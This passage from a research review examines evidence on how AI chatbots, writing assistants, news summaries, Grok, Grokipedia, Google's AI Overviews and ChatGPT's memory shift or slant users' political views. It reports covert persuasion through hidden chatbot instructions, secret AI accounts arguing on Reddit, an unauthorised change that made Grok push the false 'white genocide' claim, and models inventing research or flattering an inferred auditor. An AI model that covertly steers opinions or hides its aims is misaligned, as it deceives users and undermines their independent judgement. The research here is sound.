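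A side test gives better evidence on duration. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 4,423 participants a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. One instruction was to argue that social media is good for mental health, without volunteering any harms or disclosing that it was taking a side. The other was to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot.

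The one-sided instruction moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the shift came from two statements about harm. Participants became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider social media harmful. Their views on banning it for under-16s did not change significantly. The chatbot seems to have changed people's beliefs about the evidence more than their views on policy. This test was not preregistered, but it had a large sample and repeated measurements, which most studies of undisclosed slant lack.

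Overt persuasion fades at a similar rate. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some of their participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In the social media test, a little over a third remained after five weeks.

If the overt conversation about basic income faded equally fast, its effect after a month would be about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations. Stealth persuasion had an effect of 0.068 among people who encountered the arguments (the complier effect), so the overt effect would be about twice as large rather than ten times as large. This comparison is rough because the rate of fading comes from other issues in another country. It may also overcorrect for fading, since nearly half of the people who encountered basic income did so for the first time in the last three weeks. Still, it suggests that the asides may have been more persuasive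 for their length than the headline figures imply.

Velez and colleagues had planned to measure directly whether the shifts lasted, with another survey four weeks after the first. They cancelled it because the stealth effect was very small, so nobody knows how much of either shift remained.

### What users noticed

The stealth chatbot made people slightly more suspicious. Compared with the control group, the stealth group thought the chatbot was trying harder to persuade them and rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased. Their willingness to recommend it to a friend and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.11 standard deviations lower. These differences are small, but each is more than three times as large as the shift in views on basic income.

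They were only just significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Neither people's trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages they sent differed significantly between the groups. Participants were paid for ten conversations a week, which would have kept many of them using a chatbot they had begun to dislike, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary customers would leave. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more watchful than unwarned customers.

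Velez and colleagues see a commercial reason for companies to hold back, since more users would notice if a chatbot raised political topics more often or argued harder. This assumes that users object to what they notice, but someone who agrees with a chatbot's politics may not mind. Apart from a small number of neutral participants, the experiment tested only arguments against people's existing views.

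### Reasons the true effect could be smaller or larger

The study's design probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have firm opinions on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. The study also paid people to use the chatbot and suggested economic topics, which created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

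Other features of the experiment may have reduced the effect. The researchers chose a restrained instruction and used unmodified models, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training and other adjustments after a model's initial training can raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Even if the full increase applied here, the stealth effect would rise only from 0.034 to about 0.05. Steering the chatbot towards biased sources might increase it more. Participants had also been using the chatbot for only about four weeks, while many people have used a commercial one for years.

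The choice of model may have mattered too. In a preliminary experiment with overt conversations about basic income, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. Only 28% of participants in the main experiment ever switched to Claude, so DeepSeek, the less persuasive model, probably wrote most of the arguments.

### What the experiment rules out

The experiment is strong evidence against the specific fear that a company could covertly produce the large shifts in opinion seen in survey experiments by adding a line to its chatbot's hidden instructions. The chatbot had very little effect, even with eight weeks, a favourable topic and help from the home page. The paper came out on 25 November 2026, and critics do not seem to have published a response yet.

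Velez and colleagues go further and conclude that an AI company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect. Their main experiment can't establish this, because the overt conversation was more open than the asides, was entirely about the policy, and contained four times as many words about it. Any of these differences could have made it more persuasive.

The social media test helps to separate them. The chatbot concealed its lean, but the participants were already discussing the subject, and their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues treat this test as similar to overt persuasion because they had directed people to the topic. But it may be the more relevant result for someone worried about hidden slant, because it shows that a chatbot can shift opinions without disclosing its aim when the conversation is about the right subject, although the researchers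 had to pay people to have that conversation.

That condition is easier to meet with search summaries and writing assistants. Someone who searches for raw milk may get a slanted summary, and someone writing a post about social media may get slanted suggestions in every sentence. In both cases the person has already chosen the topic, so the tool avoids the difficulty of changing the subject, which held back the stealth chatbot. The influence of these tools is still limited by how often people search or write about disputed subjects, which the experiment did not measure.

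The experiment also provides little evidence about latent bias, since the stealth and control groups used the same two models. A default lean can show up in answers on many subjects, while the hidden instruction covered just one. The shift of 0.034 on basic income therefore doesn't estimate how years of slightly slanted answers about taxes, policing and history might change someone's general outlook. That effect could be smaller, since nobody is trying to persuade, or larger, since the slant is present whenever the person asks about such a subject.

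The experiment gives reason to give less weight to some laboratory results. In most of the experiments on history summaries, search pages and writing assistants, participants had to engage with the subject and answered questions within minutes. In the main experiment, people were free to talk about something else, and the social media test shows that much of an initial shift can disappear in a few weeks.

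### Other studies outside the laboratory

A field experiment on Reddit had a quite different result. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts for about four months in ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. They did not know that an AI was arguing with them, but they had asked for someone to try to change their mind. The delta count has no comparison group and does not measure how far opinions moved.

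Getting people's attention is harder when they have not invited an argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy for an AI and that getting attention is the main obstacle. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is modest for a technology that can produce arguments at almost no cost.

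Evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections also suggests that attention is scarce. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models moved people's views further than a group of experts that included world champion debaters. But Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that when one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertising.

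Other long-running studies have measured something other than opinions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some of the models adapted to the user, but several changes in how people related to the AI came mainly from repeated use. Familiarity may therefore matter over periods much longer than a laboratory session, though these participants were asking for advice.

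The most useful design for studying latent bias may come from research on loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, even though most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. Adding political questions to such an experiment would show whether ordinary chatbot use shifts opinions, including any effect of a default slant that every user encounters. The result would depend on what people read during the break, and two weeks may be too short for the effects of years of use to fade.

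## What models do to the opinions in text they edit and summarise

In most of the experiments with writing assistants and chatbots, researchers introduced the slant themselves. Audits test what models do to a text when nobody has told them to take a side. An auditor gives a model some text to edit or summarise, then compares the opinions in the result with those in another text, usually the original. Most audits don't ask readers what they think about the issue, so they can show that a model adds slant but not that the slant changes anyone's opinion.

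### Posts rewritten under instructions to keep their meaning

Tsirtsis and colleagues audited nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They used two existing collections of human writing, labelled by which side each text takes. One contains tweets on six topics, including feminism, atheism and Donald Trump, and the other contains single sentences from websites on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. Both cover abortion, so there are 13 topics in all. The researchers told the models to improve the tweets and turn the sentences into posts, keeping "the user's voice and meaning".

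The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each topic, they calculated an average list for the human texts in favour and another for those against. The more a new text's list resembled the favourable average rather than the opposing one, the closer its score was to 1. The final score combined the results from five embedding models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. On the human texts, the scores matched the correct side for about 87% of tweets and 90% of website sentences.

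The bias is the score after editing minus the score before. Gemma 3 12B made tweets more favourable to feminism, abortion, concern about climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, apart from a few combinations of model and topic with no clear bias. Making posts blander would not by itself explain these biases, because it would lower the scores of favourable posts and raise those of opposing ones, and in a balanced sample these changes would roughly cancel out.

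One tweet, tagged #feminist, said that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B turned this wry complaint into a slogan from someone "proud to stand up" for such a world and "unapologetically beautiful". The tweet was already feminist, but the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

The main analysis leaves out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, since few users would knowingly post them. Some models produced many of these. For example, one tweet read "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", with the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral took the sarcasm literally and made up research, writing that "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer" and adding the hashtag #ClimateAction.

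The table shows how often texts changed sides with Gemma 3 12B and with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the audit. The figures are percentages of the texts that started on each side.

| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | Luna: against to for | Luna: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Concern about climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
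| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Luna changed far fewer texts than Gemma did, but on most topics the two models' changes went in the same direction. Random scoring errors would not favour one direction this strongly.

A systematic error could explain the results, though. The score measures resemblance, and people who attack feminism on Twitter may write more angrily or sarcastically than people who defend it. If so, making a post more cheerful would make it look more favourable to feminism, even if its position stayed the same. This might also explain the result for atheism, because the paper's examples of tweets against atheism are Christian posts, one of them a list of commandments, and an uplifting tone suits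 religious posts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that their measure responds to ideology. When they told Gemma to adopt a more conservative viewpoint, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. So the score measures more than cheerfulness, but human readers would have to judge how much of the measured bias is a real change of position.

### Whether models edit towards their own opinions

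The researchers also had each model complete a statement beginning "I believe that" about each topic, and scored these statements in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias it introduced was 0.41, so stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Models tended to speak well of atheism but to shift posts against it when editing.

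Many audits of political bias consist only of questions about a model's opinions. If the atheism result generalises, such an audit could be wrong about even the direction of a model's editing bias. The answers may also be unstable. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's measured position depends partly on who it infers is asking.

Some of the bias may arise because models rewrite too much. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compared how people and models edit arguments to make them more suitable for a discussion. People tended to make self-contained edits that preserved the meaning, while models often made scattered changes that altered it. If a model replaces most of a post about feminism, the new text is likely to resemble what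 the model typically writes on the subject, which is probably favourable.

### How readers see the writer

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* relies on human readers rather than a scoring program. Before seeing any AI text, the 1,501 writers in its main study rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote their own paragraph on each. The model then worked from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph.

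Another 10,017 people each rated ten paragraphs on 29 qualities, including the writer's political stance and likely income. The researchers did not tell them that AI might be involved. Every writer had also written a paragraph alone, so the researchers could compare how raters saw the same person with and without AI.

The two versions differed on all 29 qualities. On 100-point scales, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 0.8 points less open to changing their views. They also seemed friendlier, more hopeful and less angry, and the odds of seeming more educated were about five times as high.

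The researchers compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. They made this comparison because many people express themselves more timidly than they feel, so AI could in principle have corrected a false impression.

This distortion makes opinions more extreme without favouring a side, unlike the bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. If supporters and opponents of a proposal both seem surer than they are, readers will overestimate how divided people are, but they may still judge correctly which side has more support. A model that pulls posts towards feminism could mislead readers about which side has more support.

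*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that extensive AI use led to a 70% change in the stance of essays, from for or against to neutral. The findings may differ because the model in the UK study always received the person's stance in some form and had to express it, while someone who leaves most of an essay to a model may never tell it which side to take.

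Giving the model a full draft reduced distortion but did not prevent it. Readers rated 20 qualities on 100-point scales, and the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating, 6.0 when it was told to "improve" the writer's paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it.

### Whether writers corrected the text

Writers left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged, and when they did edit one, they typically kept about 96% of the text. The researchers found similar distortions whether or not they counted these edits.

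When asked whether they would be okay with AI making them seem more extreme, writers gave an average answer of only 35 out of 100. Yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

One reason may be that a clearly stated view also sounds strong. Readers who thought a writer was more extreme tended to find that writer clearer (a correlation of 0.52) and more confident (0.60). A writer who likes the clarity may not notice that the text also makes them sound more extreme and confident.

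In a follow-up with 769 new writers, the researchers asked the models not to distort the writer's stance and told them that AI tends to make people seem more extreme. Perceived extremeness rose 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that was not significant. Software that picked the least distorting of several drafts, using predictions based on earlier readers' ratings, reduced the increase to 3.4 points. But it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI version to their own, from 59% of cases to 49%.

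Two later experiments tested how the distortions affect readers. In one, 802 people could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, who might return some of it. They entrusted about 1.6 pence more to authors who had used AI. In the other, 7,996 people gave their opinions on proposals before and after reading paragraphs about them. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

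AI's advantage in persuasion was 2.9 points where it had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and there was no significant advantage where it had changed them least. The researchers conclude that the persuasive effect comes specifically from distortion. That seems too strong, because AI also changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. A vague paragraph persuades few people, so the gap may exist mainly because AI improves bad writing.

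### News summaries in web browsers

A model has less room to embellish when it summarises, but it has to decide what to leave out. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* covers 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets. In early 2026, the researchers opened each article in Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity Comet and used the browser's built-in summary feature. GPT-5.2 then rated the articles and summaries from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right).

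| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts with a lean | 39% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Left-leaning articles whose summary leaned less | | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning articles whose summary leaned less | | 53% | 28% | 19% |

The browsers removed slant much more often than they added it, and on average about 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. But around 70% of slanted articles got summaries that were at least as slanted, and Comet barely reduced the overall share of slanted text.

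Reducing slant unevenly can favour one side. The browsers toned down 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans, but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, both figures were about a third. The summaries still removed more hostility than praise towards Republicans in total, even though these rates look like bias against them, because there were five times as many hostile articles about them as favourable ones. According to the published counts, coverage of both parties became somewhat less negative and the gap between them hardly changed.

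The researchers read a small sample to find out why praise disappeared more often than criticism. Praise tended to be in an article's tone, which is easily lost in a summary, whereas criticism was often the substance of the story. Edge's behaviour is harder to excuse, because it introduced its text as a "neutral" summary for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

The direction of the tilt also depended on the topic. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles got summaries that were more neutral than the original, compared with 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, the figures were 33% for right-leaning articles and 45% for left-leaning ones. Someone who mainly reads summaries about one of these subjects could see a consistent tilt that disappears in the average across topics.

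### More framing than in human summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) had less reassuring results. The study covered 27 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude, and 15,499 of their summaries of BBC articles. A summary counted as framed if it pushed a particular interpretation of the story, for example through loaded words, blame or selective emphasis.

For one story, the human-written summary said that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The word "scandal" supplies a judgement that the human summary lacks. (The rest is merely silly, since all meat comes from animals.)

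Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. To correct for their mistakes, Pastorino and Moosavi compared the votes with expert labels for 320 summaries. Experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models labelled as framed, and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each summary as 0.778 if the vote labelled it as framed and 0.163 if it did not, then averaged these values to get the framing rate of the model that wrote the summaries.

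By this measure, people framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did so on health and science. Smaller models often fell below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

### How both results can be right

The browser study compared model-written summaries with the original articles, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared model-written summaries with human-written ones. Suppose an article calls a tax plan reckless six times, a model's summary does so once, and a journalist's summary never does. The model's summary is less slanted than the article but more slanted than the journalist's summary.

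They also measured different things, since a text can contain a lot of interpretation without favouring a political side. A scandal over meat is neither left-wing nor right-wing, so GPT-5.2 would presumably have rated that summary as neutral.

Length may also have contributed. In the BBC data, framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, although the human summaries were single sentences. If those averages are right, some models wrote far more than people did and had more room to interpret. But the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation. Training seems to matter more, since models given extra training on the human BBC summaries had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their original versions.

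Most of those models are also much older than the ones in the browsers, and newer models may frame less. Nobody has run both tests on the same summaries, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the measures.

The right baseline for an AI summary is what the reader would otherwise have read, which is the whole article for some people and only the human-written summary under the headline for others.

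Other baselines produce different results. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-, centre- and right-leaning articles, and used an equal split among the summaries as its baseline for an unbiased model. Llama 3 models leaned moderately to the right on this test. But a model that wrote only even-handed summaries would fail it, because all its summaries would be in the centre.

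*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. It finds that Gemini's wording was closer to the right-leaning coverage and GPT's was slightly closer to the left-leaning coverage. Chrome's summaries also come from Gemini, but in the browser study they softened left-leaning and right-leaning articles about equally. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemini, and similar wording can reflect an outlet's style as much as its politics.

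### Models as judges of slant

Reading 41,331 summaries by hand would take years, so researchers use another model to rate them. In the browser study, human annotators checked GPT-5.2's ratings of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. Its ideology ratings matched a human's 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other (79%). However, on a measure that counts rare ratings as heavily as common ones, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.47 out of 1. Most disagreements were by a single point, which is enough to change a rating from neutral to slanted.

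Random mistakes would make some articles appear to lose a slant they never had, but would not by themselves reduce the overall share of slanted texts, which fell in all three browsers. A systematic mistake is more worrying, because if GPT-5.2 treats brisk, impersonal prose as neutral, summaries will look more neutral than articles regardless of their content.

A judge may also favour its own writing. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), three models graded the even-handedness of texts that they and others had written. Command A rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points higher than the other judges did, while the other two models rated theirs within half a point of the other judges' ratings. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge is free of this bias. Edge's summaries come from Microsoft's Copilot, which has long relied on OpenAI's models, so GPT-5.2 may have been grading text from a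 closely related model when it found the largest reduction there.

Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three models score political texts, with positive numbers for the left. On average they gave a clearly left-leaning text 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a deliberately balanced one 15.5. The models agreed closely, which made the scores look reliable, but all three apparently scored the balanced text too far to the left.

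*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports another bias that models share. Their ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If models' judgements of slant also depend on length, their comparisons of long articles with short summaries may be unreliable.

Model judges' agreement with people also varies. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three model judges correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of political lean. The researchers deliberately chose the 100 responses from the condition in which the judges disagreed most, so the judges probably match human ratings better on easier texts.

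Some safeguards are easy to add. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used a judge from a company whose models it was not testing, repeated the scoring with a second judge, hid the names of the countries and checked a sample against human ratings. Its main conclusions held up. The human check is the step most likely to expose a bias that all the models share.

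Even a change in slant that people can see may not affect how they respond to a text. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a model replace charged words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, with milder ones. Conservative raters who compared the versions side by side rated the milder ones 3.7 points less biased on a 100-point scale. But among 176 Republicans who saw only one version of each headline, the change affected neither their trust in the headlines nor their willingness to consider the argument. Models playing the part of these readers had predicted clear effects on both. In a second experiment, the model reframed the headlines instead of just swapping words, and conservatives trusted them more.

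## How slanted deployed AI products are, and how many people meet them

Most audits query a model through a programming interface, with instructions the researchers wrote. Products add the company's own instructions, and often web search or a memory of earlier conversations, any of which can change the slant. Researchers have now examined several products with these additions, including Grok's explanations of posts on X, the encyclopedia Grokipedia, Google's search summaries and ChatGPT.

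### Grok's explanations of posts on X

When someone presses "Explain this post" on X, Grok writes three bullet points of context about the post. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature with 39 pro-life and 39 pro-choice posts from their collection of older tweets. They ran Grok five times per post with web search on, using the instructions X has published for the feature. GPT-5.4 then classified the resulting 1,170 claims as pro-life, neutral or pro-choice.

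When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarised the difference as a *support bias*:

support bias = share of claims that support pro-life posts − share of claims that support pro-choice posts

The estimate was 0.24, so a claim was about 24 percentage points more likely to agree with a pro-life post than with a pro-choice one. With only 78 posts, the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38). Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones, by about four percentage points.

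This difference alone would not show that Grok is slanted, because the pro-life posts may have contained more statements that facts could support. To find the cause, Tsirtsis and colleagues kept the posts the same and removed X's four guidelines for a good explanation one at a time. One guideline is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is approving internet slang for opinions stated without caring who objects). Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20. Without it, Grok had no significant bias in either agreeing or disagreeing with posts.

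The guideline doesn't mention abortion or name a side. Grok seems to have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream view it should challenge. When Gemma edited tweets about abortion, it moved them the other way, towards the pro-choice side. The tasks differ, but one general sentence from a company seems able to outweigh a model's default lean.

The audit covers one topic and relies on one model to sort the claims. The researchers also recreated the feature instead of pressing the button on X, and they did not test whether the explanations changed readers' opinions.

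### The "white genocide" episode

Grok's instructions are public because of an earlier incident. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate the country's white farmers. xAI, Grok's developer, said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on and to monitor it around the clock.

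Users noticed the May 2025 slant within hours because Grok brought up South African farmers in answer to a question about baseball. Its slant on abortion is much harder to notice because the context it gives is about the post, and a reader who sees three bullet points can't tell that a post on the other side would have received less support. The hidden instruction in the experiment by Velez and colleagues avoided the May 2025 mistake by telling the chatbot to wait for a relevant conversation.

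When companies try to steer their chatbots, the clumsy attempts are the ones that become news, and nobody knows how many subtler ones there have been. We therefore can't conclude from this episode that the public usually catches them.

### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Elon Musk considers biased to the left. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that much of its text closely followed Wikipedia, but that articles on elected officials and controversial subjects followed it less closely. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. These included dozens of citations to sites such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Infowars, a conspiracy site.

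Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, looked at the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles and found Grokipedia versions of 17,790. About a third of the Grokipedia versions were very similar to Wikipedia's, and the rest differed substantially. The researchers estimated political lean by scoring the news outlets each article cited, using data on the politics of the outlets' social media audiences.

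The sources had hardly changed in articles where the two versions were similar. Where the versions differed, Grokipedia's sources were further right on average, although many individual articles moved left and the outlets it cited most still leaned left overall. The shift was largest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Sources measure slant only indirectly, since an article can cite a left-leaning newspaper to disagree with it.

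The rewritten articles were also harder to read, requiring about 17 years of schooling by a standard readability formula, compared with 11 for Wikipedia's versions. In the history experiment, the AI summaries were easier to read than Wikipedia and people remembered more from them, so Grokipedia may lack an advantage that chatbot summaries have.

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of only six pairs of articles from Grokipedia and Wikipedia. It found that Grokipedia gave more prominence to right-leaning content, though both encyclopedias leaned left overall.

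*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, from July 2026, is much larger, covering 1,394 people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek each rated every politician's Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles from −2 (strongly biased against) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers compared these ratings with the positions of each politician's party, as scored by human experts.

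On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, more often in the politician's favour than against. The direction depended on ideology:

| Party position | Change in Grokipedia's rating | Change in Wikipedia's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Further right on economics | 0.22 | (n.s.) |
| More supportive of LGBT equality | −0.10 | 0.08 |

Each number is the change in rating when a party's score rises by one standard deviation and its other positions stay the same. The largest is less than a quarter of the distance between "neutral" and "biased in favour", so these are modest tendencies across many articles.

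Grok also rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, so the result can't come from models favouring their own writing. But no human checked the ratings, and all four models probably trained on Wikipedia, so they may treat its style as the standard for neutrality. When the researchers removed their Wikipedia-based definition of neutrality from the instructions, 86% of the ratings in a sample stayed the same. This shows the definition mattered little, but removing it doesn't undo what the models learned in training.

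This problem is less likely to affect the findings on ideology. A general preference for Wikipedia's style would lower Grokipedia's neutrality ratings, but it would not explain why Grokipedia's articles are more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties than to those from left-wing ones.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google shows on its search pages, usually above the links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no search history. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

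Google says it is cautious with sensitive topics, but it does not publish its criteria. Searches about politics produced an AI overview 7.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for health and 39.9% for science.

The overall rate of 13.7% is probably far below the rate at which people see overviews, because half of the trending searches were about sport, which rarely triggered one. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen recorded what people searched for on their own computers, and about 42% of those searches triggered an overview.

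Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and had a model compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. About 7% were missing from the pages, and about 4% conflicted with something in them. On average, the overviews cited more credible sites than the ordinary search results shown with them, but citing credible sites did not make the claims noticeably better supported.

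These figures measure accuracy, which is different from slant. An overview can get a film's release date wrong without favouring anyone, and one that mentions only the benefits of raw milk is slanted even if every detail is accurate. The closest evidence on slant is the study of AI browsers, where Chrome's summaries softened left-leaning and right-leaning news articles about equally. However, each of those summaries condensed a single article. An overview typically cites about eight pages, so the model has more choice over what to include and more room for slant. No study described here has measured the political slant of overviews.

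### Why fewer clicks mean fewer checks

People are less likely to visit another website when their search shows an overview. In the April 2026 draft of their study, Agarwal and Sen estimate that an overview reduces clicks on unpaid results by 38%. People made 0.61 clicks per search when the researchers' browser extension hid the overview, and 0.38 when it did not. Showing the overview also raised the share of searches that ended without a click to another website from 54% to 72%.

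Clicks fell, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, only when the overview was at the top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appeared. When the overview was further down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. This fits the mock search-page experiment, in which summaries at the top influenced attitudes more. But Google decides where an overview goes, so the searches with lower overviews may have been different kinds of searches.

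Readers who open a source can see who wrote it, what else it contains, and whether it supports the summary. Readers who stay on the results page will mostly miss unsupported claims, and are even less likely to notice omissions, because nothing in the summary points to what the model left out. If every fact in a summary is correct, any slant comes from what it omits.

Some of the lost clicks would not have been used to check the overview, because many people open a page just to get an answer. They may read only one page, which could be more slanted than an overview based on eight. The fall in clicks shows that readers have fewer chances to catch a slanted overview, but it doesn't show that they end up with a more slanted view of the subject.

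### ChatGPT with and without memory

ChatGPT can tailor its answers to a user's earlier conversations, so two people who ask the same question may get answers with different slants. Researchers at Princeton University tested this just before the 2026 midterms (Center for Information Technology Policy, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and used a browser extension to ask ChatGPT political questions through each person's own account.

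Some questions asked for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. Others asked only for information, such as how tariffs had affected the country. The extension sent every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so comparing the two answers without memory showed how much slant varies by chance. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

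Two answers differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more when one was written with memory than when neither was. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The researchers had not told ChatGPT anyone's party, so the shift presumably came from clues in past conversations.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources were much the same with and without memory.

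Slant of this kind could have a different effect from the slant in most of the experiments. If Democrats get answers slightly more favourable to Democrats, and Republicans get answers slightly more favourable to Republicans, the two slants may cancel out, and an audit that looked only at the average answer would then miss them. Each user would still be getting some extra support for views they already held. This might strengthen people's opinions, but seems less likely to change which side they are on.

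The shift is tiny, and the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. It compares each user's answers with and without memory, so it would not reveal a slant that ChatGPT's answers had for everybody.

### How many people use these products

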